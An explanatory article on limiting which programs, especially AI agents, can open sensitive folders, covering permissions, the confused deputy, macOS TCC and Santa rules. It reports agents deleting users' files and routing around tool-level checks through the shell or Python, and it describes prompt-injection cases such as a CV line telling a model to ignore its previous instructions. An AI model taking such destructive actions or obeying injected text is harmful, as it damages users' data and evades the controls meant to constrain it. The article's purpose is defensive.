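# Application-level access control for AI tools: limiting which programs can open sensitive folders

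## Why a user's permissions do not limit an AI program

With application-level access control, an operating system decides whether to open a file based on both the program making the request and the user running it. For decades, desktop computers have based this decision mainly on the user. If a user can read a file, almost every program they start can too, including a word processor, a game or an AI agent (a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions such as opening files or running commands). Application-level control lets the computer's owner treat these programs differently, so that a spreadsheet program can open a folder of client accounts but an agent on the same machine cannot.

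Per-app permissions are older than AI agents. On Android and iOS, an app declares the permissions it wants, and the user has to grant them before the app can reach certain data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) cites this model and argues that agents need something similar. Apple's macOS has had per-app privacy rules for some folders in roughly their present form since 2018. But people now give programs on their laptops general instructions in plain language and let the programs work out which files to touch.

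### Permissions, lists and processes

When a program tries to open a file, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, decides whether to allow it. Howells's *Credentials in Linux* describes this decision in terms of a subject that acts, an object it acts on, and an action such as reading, writing or deleting. The kernel compares the subject's credentials with the object's and looks for a rule that permits the action. The subject is nearly always a process, which is a running instance of a program with its own rights.

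The oldest rules of this kind are file permissions. A traditional Unix file has a short mask that grants or denies reading, writing and execution to three classes: the file's owner, a group of users, and everyone else. An access control list is a longer version of this mask. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as a list of the "principals" with access to an object, where a principal is any entity to which the system grants authorisations. A principal doesn't have to be a person under this definition, but in practice the lists on ordinary computers name accounts.

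Linux does not consider a program's name when it decides whether the program can open a file. According to the Linux manual pages' *acl(5)*, the kernel first compares the effective user ID of the process, a number that stands for an account, with the file's owner. If they match, the owner's entry alone determines whether access is allowed. Otherwise the kernel looks for an entry for that particular user, then for entries that match the process's groups, then for the entry that covers everyone else. Windows works in much the same way. Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* lists what an entry can name, which is a user account, a group account or a logon session. The system reads the entries in order until one denies a right that the program has requested, or until the entries together have allowed all the requested rights. If it reaches the end of the list first, it refuses access. Logon sessions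 do not help to tell programs apart, because the programs that a user starts after logging in normally share the same session.

When one process creates another, the new process inherits its parent's user and group IDs. The real user ID and supplementary groups stay the same when the process loads a different program, according to the Linux manual pages' *credentials(7)*. So if a user logs in to a desktop, opens a terminal and starts an AI agent there, the desktop, the terminal, the agent and any command the agent runs all have the same user ID. On Windows, the system creates an access token at logon that records the user's identity, groups and privileges. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that every process running on the user's behalf has a copy. On macOS, permissions belong to the file and apply to all apps and processes, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy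 and TCC*.

By default, a program inherits all the permissions of the user who runs it. But an administrator can mark a Unix program to run with the rights of another user or group, and Windows can give a process a restricted version of the user's access token. The default is reasonable as long as the program does what that user wants.

### Adding the program to the rule

The user-based rule takes three inputs and returns yes or no:

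`allow(user, file, action)`

The application-level rule takes one more:

`allow(user, program, file, action)`

An invented example shows the purpose of the extra input. A bookkeeper keeps the tax returns, bank statements and payroll records of forty small firms in a folder called Clients on her laptop. Her spreadsheet program opens and changes the ledgers in it, and a backup program copies the whole folder to an external disk each night. She also uses an AI agent to sort her email, rename the invoices she downloads and draft letters, none of which requires anything in Clients. All three programs run under her only account on the laptop.

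| Program | What its work needs in Clients | What her file permissions give it |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet program | Read and write | Read and write |
| Backup program | Read | Read and write |
| AI agent | Nothing | Read and write |

She cannot fix the last row with ordinary permissions. If she removes the owner's right to read the folder, the kernel refuses the agent, but it also refuses the spreadsheet and the backup, because it checks the user ID and all three have the same one. An access control list lets her add entries for other people, but not for programs. Groups do not help either, because the three processes inherit the same group memberships from her login. Locking the folder only while the agent is running gives weak protection, because the agent runs as the owner and an owner may change the permissions on her own files, so the agent can unlock the folder.

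The difficulty is logical and no cleverer setting will remove it. She needs `allow(bookkeeper, Clients, read)` to be yes when the spreadsheet makes the request and no when the agent does, and a function cannot return two answers for the same inputs. With the program as an input the conflict disappears:

- `allow(bookkeeper, spreadsheet, Clients, read)` = yes
- `allow(bookkeeper, backup, Clients, read)` = yes
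- `allow(bookkeeper, agent, Clients, read)` = no

She could instead create another account and run the agent there. Ordinary permissions would then restrict the agent, because the kernel would treat it as a different user. But the agent would also lose access to the invoices and letters she wants it to handle, until she shared them with the new account. A sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a process and its children can access, addresses the same problem without a change of user.

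An application-level rule usually adds a second check to file permissions, and a request has to pass both. On macOS, The Eclectic Light Company notes, the privacy rules for apps can only narrow what permissions already allow. This is true even for an app with Full Disk Access, the setting that lets it read nearly all of a user's private data.

Rules of this form go back at least to 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial security policy. Military policy was mostly about secrecy, but Clark and Wilson argued that a business cares at least as much about fraud and error, and so needs to control how its data changes. In their model, a clerk changes the ledger only by running a "transformation procedure", a program that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another, such as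 by posting a debit together with the matching credit. The system keeps a list of triples, each made of a user, a procedure and the data items that the procedure may touch for that user, and refuses any execution that is not on the list. A clerk who is allowed to post invoices therefore still cannot open the ledger in a text editor. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting that security specialists held that October in response to the paper.

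The application-level rule is Clark and Wilson's triple with the action added. They could leave the action out because a procedure that only posts invoices already determines it. A spreadsheet program can read, overwrite or delete, so a rule on a laptop has to specify the action. More seriously, Clark and Wilson wanted someone to certify that each procedure left the accounts correct, and nobody certifies a desktop spreadsheet program in that sense. A list of permitted programs therefore has the form of the triple without that assurance.

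### The confused deputy

Giving rights to a program can also create a new security hole. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It was stored in a system directory called SYSX, where it recorded statistics about its own use in a file. The staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory, so that it could update the statistics no matter who was running it. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, and one user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the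 name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The licence was an application-level rule. In the notation above it amounts to `allow(anyone, compiler, SYSX files, write)`, and the system applied it correctly. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none that worked. The compiler could not simply refuse file names in SYSX, since somebody might have a legitimate reason to send output there, and a special check for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence. It could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications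 needed more than two. Meanwhile, each new permission made some previously safe program unsafe, each new restriction broke a legitimate one, and the conditions for opening a file grew until Hardy's last written version needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's solution was to replace the lists with capabilities, unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and prove the holder's right to use it. The user would hand the compiler a ticket for his own output file, and he could not make it write to the billing file by typing that file's name. Mainstream desktop systems kept their access lists, but Linux takes a related precaution, which Howells explains by reference to confused deputies. When a process opens a file, the kernel attaches that process's credentials to the open file and uses them for later checks, in case the file passes to a process with greater rights.

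A program that has more rights than whoever is directing it can use those rights on their behalf. Checking the program's identity will not detect this, because the program has permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this problem, known as a confused deputy, for AI agents. Let R be the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. The problem occurs when an agent acts on a request for which (user, resource) is not in R but (agent, resource) is. In the paper's example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers.

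The bookkeeper's agent has exactly her rights, including permission to open Clients, so it does not fit this definition when compared with her. Hardy mentions a related problem that fits better, which is that anyone who runs a program gives it their own authority. A Trojan horse exploits this. But the agent also reads email from strangers, whose words can direct it too, and compared with them it is a very privileged deputy.

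### What an AI agent changes

For decades, people have run programs with their full rights, usually without harm. Agents differ from most of these programs in when the important decisions are made. The developer of a spreadsheet program decides in advance what it will do with files, and the user picks a file from a dialog box. An agent's file operations depend on what its model produces after it starts, in response to text that neither the developer nor the user may have seen.

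Oliveira, in *Running a Bot on Your Computer* (2026), uses the example of a request to summarise `expenses.csv`. The user names only that file and does not tell the bot where to find it. The file is in the Downloads folder next to a bank statement and a tax return, and a bot with the user's permissions can open all three while looking for it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that finishing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within the authority the user delegated, so even a perfect summary would not show that the bot had kept to its job.

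Agents usually have no effective internal limits on their access either. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes agents such as OpenClaw as complete programs that run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. The parts that assemble the prompt, load add-on skills and check permissions all have those privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that agents checked access in individual tools rather than across the whole process. A file write that the file tool refused could go through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Their title compares this to ring 0, the processor mode with the fewest restrictions. The comparison is overstated because an ordinary user's account cannot do everything the kernel can, but almost everything worth stealing or losing on a personal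 laptop belongs to the user.

Agents can also do damage by mistake, without being attacked. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) relays a developer's account from Reddit. He had asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. The agent apparently mistook the path of his profile folder, written in Unix style on a Windows machine, for a stray copy it had made in the wrong place, and deleted the folder with everything in it. The developer had permission to delete the folder, so Windows did not block the command.

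Speed makes such errors harder to stop. The following month, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for someone watching the screen to save many of them. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the cause was a kind of link that makes one folder lead to another.

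Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that an AI model wrongly treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. This is *indirect* injection, because the applicant cannot access the recruiter's system and only writes something that it will later read.

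David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by training the model to give priority to its instructions or by marking which passages are data. He doubts that any such measure will prevent the attack completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises relying mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

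Suppose the bookkeeper's agent opens an emailed invoice that contains a request for the bank statements in Clients, hidden in white text on a white background. Under the user-based rule, the kernel will open the files if the agent requests them, so they are protected only if the model ignores the hidden text. An application-level rule that covers the agent blocks access even if the model follows the hidden text. However, *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access control system for agents, states that such a system can keep an agent within its permissions but cannot make it take the correct action. For example, an agent shut out of Clients could still delete every letter the bookkeeper has written.

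The rule also has to recognise the agent even when it acts through another program. In the backup accident, the agent did the deletion by running `rm`, a standard Unix command for removing files, through a shell. `rm` ran as a separate process under the developer's account, and people use the same program every day to delete files on purpose.

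## How the operating system identifies the program that asks

A rule against the agent in the backup accident would have stopped the deletion only if it also covered `rm`, or if the system could tell what had started `rm`. To apply a rule of the form `allow(user, program, file, action)`, an operating system must first identify the program. It can't rely on the displayed name, since anyone can name a file "Excel". Existing systems use six more reliable kinds of evidence.

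| Evidence | What a match proves | What breaks it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | The process started from a file in that place | Moving or renaming the file; a folder that ordinary users can write to | Low while the program stays where it is |
| Hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents | The contents are exactly those on record | Every update | High, with a new entry for each version |
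| Code signature | A particular developer issued the program and nobody has altered it since | A missing signature, or a new developer identity | Low |
| Package identity | The program belongs to a particular installed package | Running the program from outside its package | Low |
| Security label | The process started in a way that the policy provides for | Wrong or missing labels | High, because somebody has to write the policy |
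| Parent process | A particular program started this one, directly or through others | A launch through a system service | Moderate, plus a check at every launch |

### Paths, hashes and signatures

A path is the easiest evidence to collect. Safari's path, for example, is `/Applications/Safari.app/Contents/MacOS/Safari`, and a rule for that path keeps working when an update replaces the file. A rule for a folder also covers its subfolders unless the administrator exempts them, according to Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create*. But any program in the right place satisfies a path rule. If the user can write to the folder, so can an agent running under the user's account, and the file there may no longer be the one the administrator intended. For this reason, App Control for Business, a Windows feature that restricts which programs may run, by default ignores a path rule that allows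 a program if anyone other than an administrator can write to the path. Microsoft reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts hash and publisher rules, but that its acceptance of path rules depends on the file system's permissions.

A hash is a number that a standard function computes from a file's contents, and changing one byte of the file changes the number. Santa is an open-source tool that controls which programs can run on a Mac and which files they can open. It accepts two kinds of hash, which North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* explains. One covers the whole program file. The other, the CDHash, comes from the program's signature, and macOS verifies it piece by piece as the code loads into memory, so an altered program can run until it reaches an altered piece. Santa uses CDHash rules only for programs with Apple's Hardened Runtime, because macOS kills those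 programs when it finds tampering.

A hash identifies a program wherever its file is stored, but matches only one version. Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker*, about an older Windows feature for approving programs, lists this as the method's disadvantage. AI agents update often and automatically. In *macOS Tahoe 26.4* on Apple's support forum, TomCruiseMissile (2026) mentioned that Claude Code had automatically replaced version 2.1.128 with 2.1.132 on 7 May. A hash rule for the old version would have stopped matching that day. North Pole Security's *Package Rules* describes a service that automates some of the upkeep: it adds hashes as new versions appear and can retire all but the latest five.

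A failed match does more harm in a rule that blocks programs than in one that allows them. If the bookkeeper's computer lets only listed programs into the Clients folder and the spreadsheet program's hash changes, the program loses access and she finds out the next time she opens a ledger. If the rule instead blocks the agent by its hash, the agent no longer matches after an update and can read the folder, and she may never find out.

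Code signatures avoid most of this trouble. The developer's tools compute hashes of the program's code, resources and metadata to protect them from tampering (Apple's *TN3126*). The developer then signs the result with a private key, and a certificate identifies the developer (Apple's *TN3161*). On a Mac, the signature also has a "designated requirement", which Apple's *Applying code requirements* defines as the criteria for deciding whether signed code is the same code that the verifier has seen before. In an example from Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature*, the requirement for Apple Mail might be that Apple signed the program and that its identifier is `com.apple.Mail`. A new version still counts as Mail even if its program file is completely different, and no other developer can imitate Mail, because only Apple can sign as Apple.

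The identifier alone is weak evidence of who made a program, since developers choose their own and anyone could pick `com.google.Chrome`. Santa's rules therefore combine it with a Team ID, a ten-character code that Apple issues to each developer. A rule can also use only the Team ID, which saves work but covers everything the developer publishes. If one company makes both a spreadsheet program and an AI agent, a Team ID rule written to allow the spreadsheet program also allows the agent. Santa checks narrower kinds of rules first and stops at the first match, so an administrator can allow a company's programs but block one of them by its identifier. Santa can also match the developer's signing certificate, but it does not check whether the certificate has expired or Apple has revoked it.

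On Windows, an AppLocker publisher rule can specify the publisher, product, file name and version, or only some of these. Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* recommends publisher rules where possible because they hold up better when a program is updated or moved. A rule that specifies a version may still need changing when the next version comes out.

*App Control Rule Levels Comparison and Guide*, a community reference for Windows administrators, ranks hashes as the most secure way to identify a program and paths as the least. For a folder on a working laptop, a signature is usually better than a hash, because an exact match is of little use if the administrator has to repair the rule every week. Some rules use more than one kind of evidence. For example, a sample policy from North Pole Security lets one program open a file only if the program's path and Team ID are both correct.

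A signature identifies a product and its maker but not a particular copy. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes a test Mac with several copies of his own app. The privacy settings listed each copy separately without showing which was which, and removing one removed the others. A signature also does not show what a program will do, since an agent keeps the same valid signature even when it follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

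### Packages, labels and parents

Phones rely heavily on package identity. Android gives each installed app its own user ID, so the kernel can tell apps apart with the same check it uses for human users. Windows gives each packaged app a "package family name", made from the package's name and a code for its publisher. This name stays the same across versions, and *App Control Rule Levels Comparison and Guide* lists it among the attributes that a Windows rule can match. But many command-line tools, including some AI agents, are distributed as ordinary files with no package identity.

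A security label is a tag on a process or file used by an administrator's policy. Under SELinux, a security system in several Linux distributions, the policy can give a process a label based on the label of its program file, and allow only processes with that label to read certain files. This gives close control, but somebody has to write the policy and keep the labels correct. For example, a copied file normally takes on the label of its new folder. Under the default policy on Fedora Linux, most programs that a user starts from a shell run with the same broad label, so the policy treats an agent like the others until somebody writes rules for it. AppArmor, the equivalent on Ubuntu, generally finds a program's rules by its path.

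macOS marks some files and folders with a label called `com.apple.macl`, which seems to record particular apps. After the Claude Code update in May, a user called TomCruiseMissile could no longer read folders in Documents that Claude Code had written to, even from terminal programs with Full Disk Access. The user suspected that macOS was treating the label as an exclusive list that included Claude Code but not the terminals. Another participant in the thread thought that Claude Code's own sandbox was involved. Nobody in the thread established the cause.

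Evidence about the parent process can distinguish two runs of the same program. North Pole Security's *The Complete Guide to CEL in Santa Rules* includes a rule that blocks `curl`, a standard download tool, if an AI agent is anywhere in the chain of processes that launched it. Another rule blocks any shell that Excel, Word or PowerPoint starts, since such a launch is a common sign of a malicious macro. These checks take more computing than checking a signature. Santa normally remembers its decision about a program, but it must run a rule that depends on the parent again at every launch, which can slow down a machine if the program starts thousands of times a day. The parent is also less informative when a system service launches the program, because the service then appears as the parent in place of whatever requested the launch.

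### How macOS chooses the responsible application

macOS uses parentage in its own privacy checks. The system behind them is called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), and it was designed around apps that can show the user a dialog. A command-line tool has no window in which to ask. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* gives the example of an indexing app that uses a separate command, `keyindexer`, to search the user's documents. Since the command can't ask for consent itself, macOS looks for the app it belongs to and asks in that app's name. This is the responsible application, and the series of processes leading to it is the attribution chain. If the user runs `keyindexer` from Terminal instead, Terminal becomes the responsible application.

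Suppose the bookkeeper's Clients folder is inside Documents, which macOS protects. She opens Terminal and starts her agent there, and the agent writes a short Python script to rename some invoices and runs it. Her Mac now has four relevant processes:

| Process | Program | Developer | Responsible application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Terminal | Apple | Terminal |
| Shell | `zsh` | Apple | Terminal |
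| AI agent | The agent | The agent's developer | Terminal |
| Script | Python | Whoever built that copy of Python | Terminal |

If the script tries to read a ledger in Clients, macOS does the following:

1. The kernel compares the user ID of the Python process with the file's owner. They match, so ordinary permissions allow the read.
2. Because the folder is protected, the request goes to `sandboxd`, a background service, which consults TCC. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* notes that only reading files and listing folders need this approval. An app can write to the same folders with ordinary permissions alone.
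3. TCC traces the chain from Python through the agent and the shell to Terminal. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Watching Mojave’s privacy protection at work* (2018), the system log records both the process that made the request and the head of the chain.
4. TCC looks for Terminal's permissions. It checks for Full Disk Access and then for the narrower permission that covers the folder, an order that The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) observed in the log of a test app.
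5. If Terminal has either permission, the script can read the ledger. If the bookkeeper has never been asked, macOS shows her a dialog that names Terminal.

The operating system checks Terminal's permissions and ignores the agent's name. If the bookkeeper gave Terminal access to Documents a year ago for some other tool, her agent and every script it runs have that access today. If she sees a dialog for the first time and approves it, the permission goes to Terminal and will still apply when she tries a different agent there next month.

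Two published tests show this. In The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* (2018), someone ran `ls` in Terminal to list a protected calendar folder, and the log shows macOS requesting calendar access for Terminal on behalf of `ls`. In Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, a programmer wrote an app that only tried to open the calendar folder. The permission dialog named his app when he launched it from the Finder, but named iTerm, another terminal program, when he launched it from there.

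Under this design, giving Terminal Full Disk Access also gives it to every command-line tool run from Terminal's shell, including faulty or malicious ones, so the Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving it on longer than necessary. A beta of macOS 27.3 lets users give an app access to chosen folders instead of the whole disk. But according to Apple's announcement in Tsai, permissions granted earlier remain in effect, so anyone who gave Terminal Full Disk Access still has to remove it.

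An agent's access can also depend on how it starts. Background services can have their own entries in the Full Disk Access list, so an agent installed as a service may have different rights than the same agent started from Terminal. The OpenClaw manual warns that macOS may restrict access to Desktop, Documents and Downloads for terminal and background processes, and it advises users to grant access to the same "process context" that needs the files. This advice is sound, but users need to know which process that is to follow it.

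The chain is not completely reliable. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, a developer asked Apple why a Python helper did not receive the permissions of the app that launched it. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, replied that macOS generally follows the chain from child to parent, but that a child process can break the chain and macOS sometimes does not follow it as expected. In a similar test, he gave an app permission to monitor the keyboard and mouse, then moved the monitoring into a child process, which worked without a new request. In *TCC Full Disk Access denied for Endpoint Security system extension*, another developer had given Full Disk Access to a security app, but macOS still refused the app's system extension, a component that runs separately. An administrator who relies on inherited permissions, or on their absence, therefore has to test the particular combination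 of programs.

### The interpreter problem

The last row of the table for the bookkeeper's Mac shows a problem that occurs on every operating system. The script was new, but the program that ran it was Python. Python, PowerShell and the Unix shells are interpreters, which are programs that read instructions from a text file and carry them out. An interpreter's path, hash and signature are the same whatever script it runs.

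Say the bookkeeper has an old Python script that adds up payroll figures in Clients every Friday. To keep it working under an application-level rule, she permits Python to open the folder:

`allow(bookkeeper, Python, Clients, read)` = yes

The agent has no permission of its own to open Clients, but it can write a script and run it with Python, and the rule then allows the read. It may do this without trying to evade the rule. On a forum for Google's Antigravity, a code editor with AI agents, aaron_wu complained in *Permission issue of antigravity on Mac* that the models "always prefer to use terminal commands and Python commands" when merging files. The agent in the backup accident also used `rm` routinely. Small utilities cause the same problem as interpreters because they too do whatever their caller specifies. North Pole Security's sample policy allows Apple's `ls` to access a file, which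 is harmless in a demonstration but would apply whether the user or an agent ran `ls`.

One remedy is to block interpreters. Microsoft recommends that organisations using its application control block PowerShell, `wscript` and the build tool `msbuild` unless the business needs them, because attackers can use these legitimate programs to get round the controls. This may suit bank tellers, but it would prevent most coding agents and many programmers from doing their work.

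A rule can also check the command that started the interpreter, which usually includes the script's name. Santa can do this when it controls whether a program may start. But a script's name is only a path and has the same weaknesses as any other path. An agent that can edit the Friday payroll script can change what the script does without changing its name. Checking a hash of the script would catch the edit, but would require a new entry whenever the bookkeeper changed a line herself.

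Checking the parent process works better here because it distinguishes Python started by an agent from Python started by the bookkeeper. Santa can block Python from starting in the first case and allow it in the second. But the identifiers listed for Santa's file rules in North Pole Security's *File-Access Authorization* all describe the program itself, not its parent. An administrator can therefore keep the agent from running Python at all, but can't use those identifiers to let the agent run Python and block only that Python from opening Clients. ClearanceKit, another file-access tool for the Mac, includes process ancestry among its settings, according to its *Documentation*, so a file rule that checks the parent process is possible in principle.

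Agents can produce compiled programs as well as scripts. Each newly compiled program has its own hash and usually no developer's signature, so a strict list of permitted programs would stop programmers from running their own work. Santa has an optional setting that approves whatever a trusted compiler writes, on that machine only, for six months. North Pole Security recommends narrowing this, for instance to compilers started by a known development program, because otherwise an agent's output gets the same approval as the programmer's. The setting only controls which programs can run and does not give them access to protected folders.

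### AI features inside other programs

Many people use AI through a panel in a program they already have, such as a browser, code editor or word processor, rather than through a separate agent. If the AI feature runs in the host program's own process, it has the same path, hash, signature, package, label and parent as the host, so the operating system can't tell the two apart. The bookkeeper's rule, for example, lets her spreadsheet program read the Clients folder. If next month's update adds an assistant to that program, the same rule will let the assistant read Clients too.

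Moving the AI feature into a helper process does not necessarily solve this on a Mac. The Eclectic Light Company notes that helper apps are normally the responsibility of their parent app. More generally, code that runs inside a trusted program inherits that program's identity. Apple describes mandatory code signing as a way to prevent apps from loading unsigned code, so it does not protect against an AI feature that the developer included and signed.

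Users often broaden the host's access to get the AI feature to work. The reply to aaron_wu suggested turning on Full Disk Access for Antigravity. This would probably have stopped the interruptions, but the permission would have applied to the whole editor and the commands it runs, though the user only wanted an agent to merge some files.

In early 2026, Apple's Xcode, a program for writing software, had a built-in assistant that used Anthropic's Claude and could also run Claude Agent as a separate program. In the Apple developer forum post *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, drewolbrich reported that the built-in assistant could read files on the Desktop when the user attached them to a chat. The agent needed its own permission, which drewolbrich had accidentally refused. Part of the difference may come from the attachments, because macOS treats some ways of choosing a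 file, such as an Open dialog or drag and drop, as consent. But the TCC database contained separate entries for the agent, so the operating system could refuse Claude Agent a folder without refusing it to Xcode, as the bookkeeper would like to do with her spreadsheet and its assistant.

### Giving the agent an identity of its own

Xcode's separate agent also shows how this remedy can go wrong. Claude Agent did not appear in the privacy settings, so drewolbrich couldn't reverse the refusal there. Apple's reset command failed because the agent had no bundle identifier, the name that identifies a Mac app. macOS had recorded the agent under its path, which was inside the user's home folder and included the version number 26.3. An agent in a folder for the next version would presumably need new permissions. drewolbrich deleted the entries from the database by hand and restarted the service, which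 few bookkeepers would do.

The program that starts an agent can help by giving up responsibility for it. Qt Creator, another code editor, used to be the responsible application for every program its users tested in it. Its developers had to add explanations of why the editor might access contacts, calendars or photos, even though it needed none of them. They found that a program can set an option when it launches another so that macOS makes the new process responsible for its own permissions. Qt reports that this let them remove the explanations, although some programs then had to declare rights they had previously inherited from the editor. If a terminal or editor launched AI agents this way, macOS would name the agent in its permission requests, and the user could refuse the agent access without taking any away from Terminal.

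A separate signature makes the agent easier to recognise, but only the agent's developer can provide one, and its identifier must differ from the host's. A rule that uses only the Team ID will still treat the agent and the host as the same. The signature also covers only the agent's own process. When the agent runs Python, the new process has Python's signature, and the interpreter problem returns.

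When an agent has a separate user account, every process it starts also runs under that account. The kernel can then deny Python access to a folder when the agent runs it and allow access when the bookkeeper does. Windows has begun to give some agents their own accounts. The drawback is that files must be shared between accounts. An assistant inside a spreadsheet also cannot have a separate account while it runs in the spreadsheet's process.

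Santa can do something similar within one account. Since version 2026.9, customers of North Pole Security's management service have been able to tag each run of Claude Code and everything it starts. In the company's example, `claude-code-4521-18734`, the numbers identify a single run, and other rules can check for a general `claude-code` tag. Unlike a signature, the tag carries over when the agent starts a shell and the shell starts Python. Santa's documentation describes the tag as a condition for starting programs, so on its own it does not protect a folder. It also covers only the agent and the processes it starts. If the bookkeeper's spreadsheet program is already open and the agent gets it to load a ledger, the spreadsheet program reads the file under its own identity, without the tag.

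## Protecting a folder with a list of permitted programs

To keep the AI agent out of the Clients folder, the bookkeeper's computer needs a list of the programs that may open it, and a component that checks the list on every attempt. The safest kind is an allowlist, which names what the system permits and refuses everything else. Hers might look like this:

| Program | Read | Write | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
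| Spreadsheet program | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Backup program | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Finder, the Mac's file manager | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| AI agent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Any other program | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The agent's row is only an illustration, because the last row would block the agent anyway. The last row also blocks the agent's next version, a rival agent she tries out, and any shell or Python process that an agent starts. A rule against the agent alone would miss all of these. Finder is on the list because she needs some way to add new clients' papers and remove old ones.

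She will probably notice problems with this default within a week. Her Friday payroll script stops working because it runs in Python, and adding Python to the list would also let the agent's scripts open the folder. The backup program can copy the ledgers but can't restore them to the same folder. Many programs save a document by writing a new copy and swapping it for the old one, so the spreadsheet program may need permission to delete after all. Searching for text inside the ledgers may also fail unless she lists Spotlight, the Mac's search service.

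### What happens when a program opens a file

On a Mac, a security program can use Apple's Endpoint Security framework to approve or refuse file operations. Elastic's *macOS vs. Windows* notes that developers need an entitlement from Apple to build one. Kevin Elliott, an engineer in Apple's developer support, describes the sequence in *Endpoint Security Framework deadline*. Suppose the bookkeeper uses Santa and her agent tries to read `ledger.xlsx`:

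1. The agent makes a system call that gives the file's path and the kind of access it wants.
2. The kernel receives the call and does its own processing. Ordinary file permissions allow the read.
3. The kernel holds the call, sets a deadline and sends a message to Santa's system extension, which runs outside the kernel. The message identifies the file and the requested access (Apple's *es_event_open_t*). It also describes the process, including its path, its parent and its code signature.
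4. Santa finds the rule that matches the path most closely and compares the agent's signature with the programs on that rule's list.
5. The agent is not on the list, so Santa replies that the kernel should refuse.
6. The kernel completes the call with an error, and the agent never gets the file.
7. Santa logs the attempt and notifies the user.

The log entry contains the rule's name, the file's path, the decision, the user, the process, its process ID, and its parent's process ID. When the process is Python, an administrator can use the parent's ID to find out whether the agent started the script.

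The deadline in step 3 matters because the program that made the call has to wait. In the case Elliott discusses, the deadline was 15 seconds, but macOS terminated the developer's extension after only 5 or 6. Elliott attributed this to a delay of about ten seconds before the extension received the message. He advises developers to process each event in less than 100 milliseconds. According to Apple's documentation in Elastic, the system kills an extension that replies too late. Apple has since added functions for handling deadlines. In *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, an Apple engineer explains how an extension can detect that it missed a deadline and that the framework replied in its place.

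To meet its deadlines, ClearanceKit allows requests it cannot check in time. A dashboard shows how many it allows unchecked per second. Its rules are therefore reliable only while it can keep up, and Elliott warns that an attacker could overload such a tool on purpose. An agent might do the same by accident. The agent that deleted 48,000 files was making more than 400 deletions a second, though there seems to be no published measurement of the load at which ClearanceKit starts to allow requests unchecked.

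Security products on Windows normally check file operations with a minifilter, a kernel driver that can act both before and after an operation. This gives developers more control than Apple allows.

Checking only file openings would not enforce the whole table, because a program can delete a file without opening it. Endpoint Security has separate events for opening, deleting, renaming and cloning files, and for listing a folder's contents. It can report some other operations but not block them. In the version that Elastic examined, one of these was `stat`, the call that returns a file's size and dates. A program with the name of a ledger could therefore get the date the bookkeeper last changed it, even if it cannot read the contents.

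### Writing the rule in Santa

Santa consists of a system extension that makes decisions from a local database, a program that notifies the user, and tools for managing them (North Pole Security's *Santa*). It has four types of file rule:

| Rule type | Effect |
|---|---|
| `PathsWithAllowedProcesses` | Only the listed programs can open these paths |
| `PathsWithDeniedProcesses` | Every program except the listed ones can open these paths |
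| `ProcessesWithAllowedPaths` | The listed programs can open only these paths |
| `ProcessesWithDeniedPaths` | The listed programs can open anything except these paths |

The first type suits the Clients folder. If she keeps it in a folder called Work inside Documents, the main settings would be:

```
Path                        /Users/bookkeeper/Documents/Work/Clients
IsPrefix                    true
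RuleType                    PathsWithAllowedProcesses
AllowReadAccess             false
AuditOnly                   false
ParentDirectoryProtection   enforce
```

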